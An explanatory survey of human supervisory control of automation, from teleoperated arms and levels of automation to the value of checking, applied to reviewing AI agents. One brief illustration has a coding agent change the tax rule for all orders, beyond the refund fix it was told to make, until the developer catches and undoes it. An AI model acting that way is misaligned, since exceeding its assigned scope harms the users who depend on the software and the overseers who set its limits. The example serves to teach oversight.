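# Human supervisory control of automated systems and over-trust in delegation

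## What a supervisor of automation does

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, lets the system carry them out, watches what happens and steps in when needed. The supervisor is responsible for the result. Pilots supervise autopilots, power plant operators supervise the plant's controllers, and programmers now supervise software that writes code. Engineers and psychologists have studied this job since the 1960s, partly because delegation saves effort only if the supervisor stops attending to every detail, which can cause them to miss a system failure. Over-trust, meaning trust higher than the system's reliability on the task warrants, makes missing a failure more likely.

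Supervisory control differs from manual control in who closes the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring the state of something, comparing it with the state wanted, and acting on the difference. Under manual control, a person closes the loop, as a driver does when holding a steady speed with the pedal. Under supervisory control, a machine closes the loop while a person oversees it. With cruise control, for example, the car's computer measures the speed and adjusts the throttle, while the driver chooses the speed, watches the road and brakes. A fully automatic machine runs with nobody standing by to adjust or stop it. There are many stages between manual and fully automatic control. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without the person, from suggesting actions to acting unasked. For remote-controlled robots, *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) puts direct manual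 control at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other, where the person gives very general commands and the robot needs substantial intelligence.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report from a US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors, actuators (the motors and valves that act on the world) and the task environment. In the broad sense, the computer only has to do some complex translation between the person and the process, such as condensing raw data into a display or turning a short command into detailed movements without immediate feedback on whether they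 worked.

Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer, may be unable to tell whether it is acting on fresh measurements or playing out a fixed sequence. The difference shows when something unexpected happens, because only a computer that acts on fresh measurements can correct for it. In their simplest example of supervisory control, which needs hardly any computer, an elevator operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

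### From hot cells to the sea floor

The idea of supervisory control came from work with mechanical arms. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* dates the first modern ones to about 1945, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built them to handle radioactive material in a sealed "hot cell". The operator moved a master arm outside the cell, and a slave arm inside copied the movement. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkage, and with closed-circuit television the operator could work from any distance.

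An operator controlling a distant machine gets delayed feedback. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, so an operator on Earth who moves a remote arm there sees the result too late to correct it. The safe tactic is to make a small move, wait, look, and move again, but this is slow. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) summarizes experiments showing that a delay could multiply the time for a task by four or more.

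Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote end, "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". The person sends a goal instead of a movement. The remote computer works out the movements and corrects them using its own sensors, so the person waits through the delay once per instruction instead of once per small movement. According to Sheridan, this helps even without a delay, because a computer next to the arm can react to a collision or a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

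Undersea vehicles posed the same problem. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which takes roughly a second to travel each mile. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what people and computers could each contribute to such vehicles, though readers now mostly remember the report for its ten-level scale of automation. By the time Sheridan published the book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* in 1992, the term "supervisory control" had long been used for more than mechanical arms. The 1984 workshop report already applied it to aircraft, ships, chemical plants, power generation and factory robots. The book, as quoted by Goodrich (2013), describes the older practice of teleoperation as "direct and continuous control" of a robot. In supervisory control, commands pass through a computer and are sent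 only occasionally.

### Plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions, which Sheridan and Hennessy set out as a cycle. Planning means deciding what to give the computer to do, with what subgoals, and when to stop. Teaching, called "instructing" in the workshop report, means putting the plan into a form the computer can execute. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments while it continues. Intervening means interrupting the automatic operation to switch tasks, take over by hand in an emergency, or make a repair. Learning means drawing lessons from the experience to improve the next plan.

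A supervisor's tasks form a cycle, but they repeat at different rates. The supervisor monitors and adjusts the automation almost continuously, gives it new instructions some time after intervening, and uses what they have learned to revise the plan only at long intervals. A supervisor can therefore catch every fault that occurs in a day without ever changing the plan that causes them.

The list has varied a little. In *Automation*, an undated note, Sheridan counts six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening in it. That seems sensible, since an operator can see that an arm has stalled without knowing whether a nut has seized or a motor has failed, and the right response differs. In Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 description, the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, corrects, and finally trusts the subordinate to do as directed. By 1984 learning had replaced trust as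 the last item, but trust remained part of the job. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that an operator's behavior depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it is. An operator who distrusts a sound system may spend so long checking it that doing the work by hand would be quicker.

### Teaching an arm to unscrew a nut

NUT-OFF, a 1978 program that takes a nut off a bolt, shows the five functions on a small scale. It was written for SUPERMAN ("supervisory manipulation"), a system built at MIT by Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's. SUPERMAN joined a master arm and a slave arm from Argonne to a box of special-purpose buttons and a minicomputer with 64 kilobytes of memory. Brooks and Sheridan list the program line by line.

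The operator plans the task before pressing any button. The operator wants one program that works for every nut, whatever its position and orientation, so they declare the positions "relative". The computer then stores each position as a distance and angle from the first grip and recalculates it for every new nut. Because SUPERMAN has no machine vision, the operator also plans for a person to find each nut and put the hand on it.

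The program for unscrewing a nut takes fourteen lines. To teach the task, the operator steers the slave hand onto a nut, presses a button to record the position, sets a gripping force, turns the hand 180 degrees and records the position again. The next command pulls the hand back along the bolt. The program's only decision depends on the resistance to this pull. If the resistance exceeds a set force, the nut is still on the thread, so the hand moves forward again, lets go, and goes back for another half turn. If it stays below the limit, the program treats the nut as free and ends.

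That one test makes NUT-OFF supervisory control in the strict sense. The computer estimates the force from the load on the arm's joints and uses that estimate to choose its next movement, without further input from the operator.

The operator monitors the program as it runs. Two television screens show the arm, and a marker in the program listing shows the current command. On a first trial, the operator can also step through the program one command at a time. If the arm hits something, the computer backs it away, sounds a series of beeps and flashes a warning.

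The alarm sounds only when the force is excessive. If the jaws slip off the nut during the pull, the arm meets almost no resistance, so the force test gives the same result as it would for a free nut. The fourteen-line program has no check for this and ends normally with the nut still on its bolt. An operator who waits for a beep instead of watching the picture would miss the failure.

The operator can intervene simply by pressing STOP or a red panic button that cuts the power. The operator can also pull on the master arm, but this was harder to design for than switching off an autopilot. While the computer moves the slave arm, the master stays still, so their positions no longer match and an abrupt handover would make the slave jump. SUPERMAN preserves the mismatch at the moment of takeover and then removes it gradually.

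The operator learns between runs, editing the lines that did not work and saving the version that did. Brooks and Sheridan then joined NUT-OFF to a second program that drops the nut in a bucket, and put both on a single button. The machine did a little of the learning too, as the programs for fetching and returning tools recorded small shifts in the tool rack's position and used the new position next time.

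### What the SUPERMAN experiments measured

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared the system with four kinds of manual control. The crudest used on-off switches, and the next crudest used a joystick. In the other two, the operator held the master arm, with or without force feedback, which lets the operator feel what the slave arm touches. The six tasks were fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, sorting thirteen blocks into two buckets, turning a valve, and digging. Operators worked with one or two camera views, and the experimenters recorded times and errors, such as collisions and dropped tools, over 680 runs.

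Supervisory control was faster than control by switches or joystick. It also outperformed the master arm without force feedback on tasks where touch matters. Operators with force feedback were slightly faster than the supervised computer but more prone to errors. In Brooks and Sheridan's fuller account, the master arm outperformed supervisory control in sorting and digging, with or without force feedback. Untrained operators gained more from supervisory control than trained ones.

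These results deserve some caution. Three people did four of the tasks, but only Brooks, who had over 200 hours of practice, did the valve and digging tasks. For the nut and valve tasks, the experimenters did not time supervised runs, but added the computer's fixed running time to the time a person took to place the hand on the target. The reported times also excluded teaching, since each program was ready before the run began. This exclusion considerably overstates the advantage of supervision for a job done once, but hardly matters for a job repeated a thousand times. Sheridan and Verplank had expected supervision to overtake manual control once a task was complex enough, even with programming time included, and the SUPERMAN data neither confirmed nor refuted this.

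However, the tests put supervisory control at a disadvantage because they had no signal delay, the problem it was invented to deal with. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, tested a comparable system with and without a three-second delay, and found an advantage for supervisory control in both cases.

Some of the side observations are more useful today than the timings. In the sorting task, operators occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the arm carried the block to the wrong bucket. This is a new kind of mistake, in which the machine correctly executes a wrong instruction, so no force alarm will sound. Brooks and Sheridan also noticed afterwards that people had asked for rests between manual runs, complaining of fatigue and boredom, but had done the supervised runs back to back. They had not set out to measure this, and short runs with a button to press every few seconds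 are weak evidence about watching a machine for hours.

Brooks also ran a small experiment in which two people watched the slave arm trace a random path, took control when it crossed a marked circle, and steered it around an imaginary wall. Both finished about two seconds sooner on average with the master arm than with the joystick. With the joystick, both strayed furthest from the ideal path just after taking over and at the corner, by up to 7.2 inches. Brooks and Sheridan judged these deviations too large to be caused by the equipment alone and attributed them partly to reaction time.

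### Terms for trust and checking

The nut that stays on its bolt is a convenient example for the vocabulary of the field. Reliability is the share of occasions on which a system does a task correctly under given conditions. If NUT-OFF frees 95 clean nuts out of 100, its reliability on clean nuts is 95 percent, and on rusty ones it may be far lower. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a check detects. An operator who notices three of the five failures has a catch rate of 60 percent, and the share of bad results that get through is

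(1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02, or two in every hundred.

The slipped grip is a silent defect, an error that sets off no alarm, fails no test and gives no other visible sign. People catch silent defects only if they go and look.

Trust is an attitude, the supervisor's expectation that the system will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting the system's work or leaving it to run. The two usually go together, but an operator who doubts NUT-OFF may still press the button because the dive is nearly over. Calibration is how closely trust, or confidence, matches actual reliability. A well-calibrated operator would relax when the nuts are clean and watch closely when they are rusty.

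Suppose the procedure requires the operator to check the picture after every half turn, but the operator checks only after every fifth and misses a slip. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less than a stated standard requires, so that failures go unnoticed. An operator shows automation bias by following the computer's advice, or taking the silence of its alarm as proof that all is well, instead of inspecting the bolt. An operator who no longer knows the state of the job well enough to take it over is out of the loop.

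A few more terms apply to AI systems. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A reviewer is a supervisor who checks finished output. Fluency is how smooth, complete and confident an output appears, whatever its accuracy. It matters because a wrong paragraph can read as well as a right one, whereas a jam in a robot arm is easy to see. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when an agent asks a person to approve many actions, until the person just clicks "yes".

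### The same job with a coding agent

A developer whose online shop miscalculates the tax on some refunds might ask a coding agent, an AI agent that edits and runs software, to fix the bug. The developer plans by deciding that the agent may change the refund code but not the payment records, and that the job is done when a refund of a discounted order is correct. The developer teaches the agent by writing this down, pointing it to the relevant files and telling it to run the existing tests. The developer monitors by following the log of commands and reading the proposed changes. The tests pass, but like the force test in NUT-OFF, they rule out only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The developer reads on, sees that the agent has changed the tax rule for all orders, stops it, undoes the edit and narrows the instruction. Afterwards the developer adds a test for ordinary orders,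 which will fail if the agent makes the same change again.

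## Deciding what to hand over and at what level

The developer in the refund example had to decide what to hand over to the coding agent and how far the agent could go before it had to ask. Research on supervisory control has mostly dealt with the second choice, under the term "levels of automation".

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale is Sheridan and Verplank's, from 1978. Later writers usually condense its ten levels to something like this:

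| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
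| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person |

The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the supervisor is distracted, the work waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the only change may be that the person knows less about what the computer does.

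These levels mostly describe who chooses an action, but a machine can also help with other parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a level separately for each of four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The settings are largely independent. For example, a doctor can choose a treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis.

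Suppose a tool sorts head scans in an emergency department, where a brain bleed needs attention within minutes. In the gathering stage, the tool collects each new scan and selects the images to show the radiologist. At a low level it shows all of them in order, and at a high level it shows the five it rates most relevant and hides the rest. In the analysis stage, it might only sharpen the contrast, or it might outline a suspected bleed and put the probability at 92 percent. In the choosing stage, it turns that assessment into a priority, either by listing the possible queues or by assigning the scan to one. In the acting stage, it moves the scan to the top of the list and pages the surgeon on call.

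Suppose two hospitals set up such a tool and rate the automation of each stage from 1 to 10. The first hospital automates gathering and analysis heavily (8 and 8) and leaves choosing and acting to people (2 and 2). The second does the reverse. Both average 5, but the radiologists have different jobs. In the first hospital, the radiologist reads images that the software has already marked and decides whom to call. The danger is that the radiologist will glance too quickly at an unmarked image and miss a bleed that the software also missed. In the second hospital, the radiologist reads every scan unaided and enters a finding, after which the software sets the priority and pages the surgeon. The software cannot bias this reading, but somebody has to notice if it pages the wrong team.

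The first hospital may not realize how much it has automated. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often replace a person's analysis even though their designers meant only to support it. The person still makes the final decision, but passively supervises the aid's analysis instead of doing their own.

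Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where person and computer are active at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. A driver who feels the car's steering corrections through the wheel is sharing control. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) suggest that trading works well when the machine can identify every situation that needs a person and give enough warning, since the person can then safely attend to something else. They expect sharing to work better when conditions can change quickly, because the person constantly feels what the machine is doing, but they concede that solid evidence for this advantage is lacking.

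### Better routine work, worse failures

Higher automation usually improves routine work, but there is concern about how people perform when it fails. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this with thirty people on a simulated control task. They varied how people and the computer divided the work of monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and they made the automation fail several times. People benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions, but only while the automation worked. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

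Some of their other results were less predictable, and they show that more automation does not have a single effect. Performance was significantly worse when a person and a computer generated options jointly than when either did it alone. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and improved situation awareness (knowing the current state of a process and where it is heading), but raised performance only slightly.

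Kaber, Onal and Endsley then studied a simulated telerobot, a robot that a person operates from a distance. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues made the results easier to compare with other work by expressing each study's findings as rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if every increase in automation goes with an increase in the thing measured, −1 if every increase goes with a decrease, and near 0 if there is no consistent direction. For the telerobot, the correlation was 0.32 for routine performance, −0.41 for performance after a failure, −0.78 for workload and −0.63 for situation awareness. Operators at higher levels therefore tended to find the job easier, but also to know less about what the robot was doing and to cope worse when they had to take over. (The later discussion of taking over covers the reasons.) In Endsley and Kaber's earlier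 experiment, situation awareness tended to rise with automation instead, with a correlation of 0.60.

Single studies disagree like this partly because they are small, so Onnasch and Wickens's group pooled eighteen of them. The average correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a complete breakdown, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Workload tended to fall (−0.24), but not statistically significantly. The harm seemed most likely when designers moved from automating analysis to automating the choice of action, as in the scan tool's step from "probably a bleed" to "put this patient first".

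Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect because higher trees fall harder ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The averages are based on rank correlations, so they do not measure how much worse recovery gets as automation increases. A study in which recovery took 2 percent longer at the higher level counts the same as one in which it took twice as long. Not every study measured failure, and the meta-analysis could rank two designs only if one clearly had more automation than the other. None of the eighteen studies compared designs like those of the two hospitals, where one automates the early stages more and the other the late stages, so a hospital cannot use the averages to choose between them.

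A designer who does have estimates of size can at least work out a break-even point. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the automation fails, *G* the gain from the higher level in each normal case, and *L* the extra loss from the higher level in each failure. The higher level pays off on average if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, that is, if *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the higher level saves a radiologist one minute per scan but adds 49 minutes of confusion to each failure, it is worthwhile only if fewer than one scan in fifty goes wrong. Harm to patients would increase *L* and make the requirement much stricter.

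### How reliable an aid has to be

The lumberjack effect concerns automation that usually works. Wickens and Dixon (2007) instead asked how unreliable an aid can get before people do better without it. They reviewed experiments on diagnostic automation, such as alarms and detection aids, and estimated that below about 70 percent reliability, people with an aid did worse on average than people without one.

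A poor aid can do harm because people often fail to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…* places the threshold for harm nearer 75 percent reliability and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore its advice. People make the opposite error with good aids. When an aid is more reliable than the person, the two together outperform the person alone but do worse than if the person accepted everything the aid reported.

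The 70 percent figure is easy to misuse, because "reliability" can hide very different kinds of error. *Dual-Task Performance* also gives its threshold as a *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 1.35. This is a measure of how well a detector separates real signals from noise, where 0 means guessing. It depends on the hit rate, the share of real signals that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Each rate is converted to a position on the standard bell curve, written *z*:

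*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.25) = 0.67 + 0.67 ≈ 1.35.

Suppose the scan tool performs exactly at this threshold and 40 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed. The tool flags 30 of the 40 bleeds, but also 240 of the 960 scans without one, so only one flag in nine is correct. A tool that never flagged anything would be useless, yet 96 percent reliable on the same scans. To use the threshold, a hospital needs to know both of the tool's error rates and how well its radiologists do unaided. The threshold is also an average over experiments, and will be lower where people do badly on their own.

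### The dispute over control rooms

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from laboratory tasks, usually with volunteers who had never done the job before. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it in licensed crews working through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Failure performance and workload did not change as the model predicted, and situation awareness rose with automation instead of falling.

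Other results were also disappointing. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had reanalyzed four simulator studies, most of them from the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research program in Norway. In one, from 2009, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with faults. Experts identified 17 probable cases in the records where an operator was out of the loop, but after closer analysis Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In an earlier experiment in France, routine work was faster with automated procedures, but there was no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

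The remaining study, from 1998, raises a more basic problem, which is how to measure a plant's level of automation. Experts had classified six plant scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classifications from the simulator's records, by measuring which automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators did the devices' work by hand. Different reasonable formulas gave different answers, and almost any classification was possible. A law about levels is of little use to plant designers if nobody can determine a real plant's level.

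Wickens and colleagues replied to the 2020 paper with five criticisms. The most serious is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The experimenters made a valve in the plant stick, while the procedure system meant to help the operators kept working. A better aid may well help people deal with a stuck valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice.

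They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With only eight crews in each group, it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed those ratings too easily.

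Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered some of this in 2018 by pointing out that the measure of situation awareness had responded to differences between scenarios, and that experiments in the same laboratory with similar methods had detected the effects they were looking for. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) they responded to all five points and kept their conclusion. They could also point to a table of six studies with professional or military participants, none of which showed worse situation awareness or manual recovery at higher levels of automation. The table is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks, because it leaves failure performance blank for Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots, which the 2014 meta-analysis cites as an example of the trade-off.

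Wickens and colleagues have the better case on the narrow question, because an experiment in which the aid never fails cannot refute a claim about failing aids. But that leaves the lumberjack effect largely untested among experts, and they call its application to real workplaces an open question. Control room designers should treat the laboratory averages as a reason to test failures with real crews, not as a prediction of the results.

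### What a level leaves out

Other critics doubt that levels are the right thing to study, whatever the experiments show. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the engineer David Kaber, who helped build the framework, listed among its conceptual problems that designers cannot use levels to identify who is responsible for the outcome or to answer the question they need answered. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, recalled a complaint from 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed large amounts of data on human performance. Without such data, a designer cannot predict what people will do at a given level.

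Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich argue that levels hide how person and machine depend on each other. A level describes a division of labor, as if each side could do its share separately. But in the second hospital, the software can set a sensible priority only if the radiologist enters the finding in a form it can use, and the radiologist can move on to the next scan only if the software shows that the page went out. The ratings of 2, 2, 8 and 8 include neither dependency. Johnson and colleagues would start the design from those dependencies, by asking what each side must be able to see, predict and change about the other.

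In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the framework, arguing that designers could simplify or extend the trade-off model to meet some of Kaber's concerns. The two approaches are also more compatible than the argument suggests. The four stages quickly show that the hospitals have given their radiologists different jobs, but working out what each radiologist needs on the screen takes the kind of analysis that Johnson and colleagues recommend.

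### Scales for AI agents

Scales for AI agents have returned to ranking automation by level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver corresponds roughly to level 5 of the 1978 scale, and an observer to level 7 or above. Naming the person's role is better than naming the machine's, because users can see from the name what they are supposed to do.

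*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for coding agents. At level 0, the agent only suggests. At level 1, it edits files and runs commands but asks before doing anything consequential. At level 2, it takes on a bounded task while the developer stays nearby. At level 3, it works towards a goal until it meets a condition that a computer can measure, such as a page loading in under a second. At level 4, several agents work in parallel on separate parts of a job. At level 5, a manager agent hands out work, checks it, and calls a person only for exceptions.

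Each level up to 3 gives one agent more freedom, but from level 4 the number of agents starts to grow. Osmani recognizes this and recommends treating the independence of one agent and the coordination of many as separate axes. A developer could, for example, run ten agents that each ask permission for everything.

The older distinction between stages also helps explain why an approver can have less control than it seems. Nothing happens without the approver's consent, but the agent has usually gathered and analyzed the information. If the approver reads only the agent's summary, those stages are almost completely automated. The approver is then like the radiologist in the first hospital, who decides on the basis of an image somebody else has marked. Osmani warns against letting the summary replace a review and wants the agent to supply the changes themselves, along with test results and logs.

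Osmani also ties the level to the task instead of the agent. The questions to ask are how quickly people would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it, and what would prove the work correct. By this standard, an agent rewriting a payment system with strong tests and an easy way back can have more freedom than one updating documentation that nobody can check against a definitive source. This is sensible engineering advice, but it is advice. Osmani does not report an experiment on whether people at higher levels miss more errors, which is the question the human factors researchers spent decades on. (How developers set these levels in practice is a matter for the later discussion of agents.)

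In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper from September 2026, Mateescu proposes five conditions for handing work to an agent instead of using levels. The user must have authorized the work and be able to withdraw that authority; the agent's scope must be limited; the user must be able to reconstruct what the agent did and why; the user must be able to interrupt or refuse it; and repeated delegation must not weaken the user's own ability to judge the work. Two agents at the same level can differ on several of these conditions. For example, two travel-booking agents may both ask for approval before they pay, but if one has a $200 spending limit and the other has the company credit card, a careless approval can cost far more with the second.

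## Deciding how often to check

A traveler whose booking agent asks for approval before each payment could study every request closely, but that would use up most of the time the agent saves. The traveler could also approve every request unread, but would then pay for the agent's mistakes. The sensible amount of checking is in between, and nobody can tell whether a supervisor trusts a system too much without estimating that amount. A person who skips a check may be over-trusting the system, or may have judged correctly that the check wasn't worth the effort.

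### What it is worth to know

In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of finding something out before acting. Ronald Howard published the theory in 1966, and Sheridan (2006) applied it in *Strategy for Optimum Acquisition of Information* to deciding which instruments are worth installing in an aircraft. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to look at a display or open a file. Knowing the state of a system is useful only if it leads someone to choose a better action than they would have chosen without knowing.

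Let *P*(*S*) be the probability that the system is in state *S*, and *W*(*S*, *A*) the worth of taking action *A* in that state. An informed supervisor finds out the state and then picks the best action for it. Averaged over all the states that might turn up, the informed supervisor can expect

Σ *P*(*S*) × [max over *A* of *W*(*S*, *A*)].

An uninformed supervisor knows only the probabilities, so has to pick one action and take it whatever the state turns out to be. The best they can expect is

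max over *A* of [Σ *P*(*S*) × *W*(*S*, *A*)].

The net value of checking is the supervisor's expected payoff with the information, minus the expected payoff without it, minus the cost *C* of checking. Checking is worthwhile if the result is positive.

Sheridan illustrates this with a system that runs normally 93 percent of the time and otherwise has a minor, moderate or severe failure. There are six possible actions. The right action for each state scores 0, and every other action gets a negative score for the harm it does. Sheridan admits that the scores are arbitrary.

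| Action taken | Normal (93%) | Minor failure (4%) | Moderate failure (2%) | Severe failure (1%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 0 | −50 | −100 | −200 | **−6** |
| Treat as a minor failure | −10 | 0 | −20 | −40 | **−10.1** |
| Treat as a moderate failure | −20 | −30 | 0 | −50 | **−20.3** |
| Treat as a severe failure | −40 | −40 | −20 | 0 | **−39.2** |
| Action A | −10 | −10 | −20 | −30 | **−10.4** |
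| Action B | −5 | −5 | −10 | −20 | **−5.25** |

The informed supervisor always responds correctly and so scores 0. The uninformed supervisor does best with action B (perhaps slowing the process down), which is never quite right but never very harmful. Action B averages −5.25, slightly better than carrying on as normal. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0 − (−5.25) = 5.25 units, and an instrument that provides it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

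In this example, checking helps mainly by letting the supervisor leave a healthy system alone, rather than by helping them handle failures better. An uninformed supervisor loses 5 units to an unnecessary precaution in 93 percent of cases, which accounts for 4.65 of the 5.25 units gained by checking.

The value of checking also depends on what the supervisor can do with the result. If action B were unavailable, the uninformed supervisor would carry on as normal and lose 6 units on average, so knowing the state would be worth 6 units. If carrying on as normal were the only option, knowing the state would be worth nothing because it could not change what the supervisor does. Monitoring a system that the supervisor cannot stop or adjust therefore does not help prevent harm.

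### How long a look stays useful

A supervisor who looks at a process knows its state at that moment, but the process keeps changing. The observation becomes less useful over time, until it predicts the current state no better than the long-run average does. Looking again updates the supervisor's knowledge but takes effort. In 1970, Sheridan proposed a model for finding the best interval between looks.

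In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review of research on the limits of human operators, Moray (1980) gives the rule that a supervisor should look again after the interval *T* that maximizes *V* − *C*/*T*, where *V* is the remaining value of the last look and *C* is the cost of a look. Waiting longer spreads that cost over more time but lets *V* fall. For many common processes, *V* − *C*/*T* has a clear peak.

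Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that up-to-date knowledge of a process is worth 10 units per minute, that this falls by 0.1 units for each minute since the last look, and that a look costs 45 units. Over an interval of *T* minutes, the supervisor gains on average

10 − 0.05*T* − 45/*T* units per minute.

The best interval is 30 minutes, which yields 7 units per minute. Checking every 10 minutes yields only 5 because the checks themselves use up too many units, and checking every 90 minutes also yields 5 because the supervisor mostly works from old information. If each check used up four times as many units, the best interval would only double, since it grows with the square root of that amount.

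Moray suggests that the main drawback of checking an instrument on a control panel is the chance of missing something important elsewhere, because a person can read only one instrument at a time. How often an operator should check one instrument therefore depends on all the others. An operator who checks a pump less often after being given a second one to watch may be responding sensibly to the extra work, and may trust the first pump as much as before.

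### A rule for reviewing finished work

People who review AI output usually check finished items instead of watching a continuous process. For them, the value of information can be reduced to a simple rule of thumb, offered here as an illustration and not as a finding from the literature: check an item when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the probability that the item contains an error, *d* is the fraction of errors the check catches, *L* is the loss that catching the error avoids, and *c* is the cost of the check. The rule assumes that the reviewer would otherwise accept the item and that the check raises no false alarms.

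Suppose an AI tool fills in customs declarations. An error that a reviewer could have caught costs the firm $5,000, and each check costs $40 in reviewer time.

| Error probability (*p*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Worth of a check | Cost of a check | Expected loss per item without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | $60 | $40 | $100 |
| 1% | 0.6 | $30 | $40 | $50 |
| 2% | 0.3 | $30 | $40 | $100 |

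With an error probability of 2 percent and a catch rate of 0.6, a check is worth $60, which is more than it costs. If the tool improves until only 1 percent of its declarations are wrong, a check is worth $30, which is less than it costs. A reviewer who then stops checking is responding correctly to the tool's improved reliability, not becoming complacent. The break-even point is an error probability of about 1.3 percent.

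The check is also worth only $30 if the tool stays as it was but the reviewer is tired or rushed and catches half as many errors. It no longer pays, but the firm still expects to lose $100 on every declaration. A manager who dropped the check and did nothing else would save $10 per item and leave that risk in place. The calculation shows only that this particular check, done in this way, is a poor use of $40. The firm could try to raise the catch rate above 0.4, find a check that costs less than $30, make errors easier to reverse, or stop using the tool for declarations. (The later discussion of improving checks explains how to measure a catch rate.)

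### What a missed failure proves

Researchers often infer complacency from missed failures. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that this inference is invalid, because even someone who checks on the best possible schedule will miss some failures that occur while they are looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an optimal monitor would check and show that the person checked less often.

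In the invented example above, the best schedule is one look every 30 minutes. If a fault appears at a random moment and is visible for only ten minutes, a supervisor who keeps to that schedule will miss it two times out of three. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.6 who checks every declaration will let 40 percent of the errors through. Neither person has neglected their job, though the schedule or the check may need improving.

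Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency", writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigations). If an employer gives one operator so many displays that even the best checking schedule misses half the faults, retraining the operator will not help.

Judging people by a standard instead of by results can also count against them. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss involving railway track workers near Doncaster, England. The team had walked back from their work site without having the line blocked to trains, and nothing had happened, so they did the same after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor. Nobody investigates walks where nothing happens, but if the chance of meeting a train was about the same both times, the team was just as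 complacent on the first walk as on the second, when someone was nearly killed.

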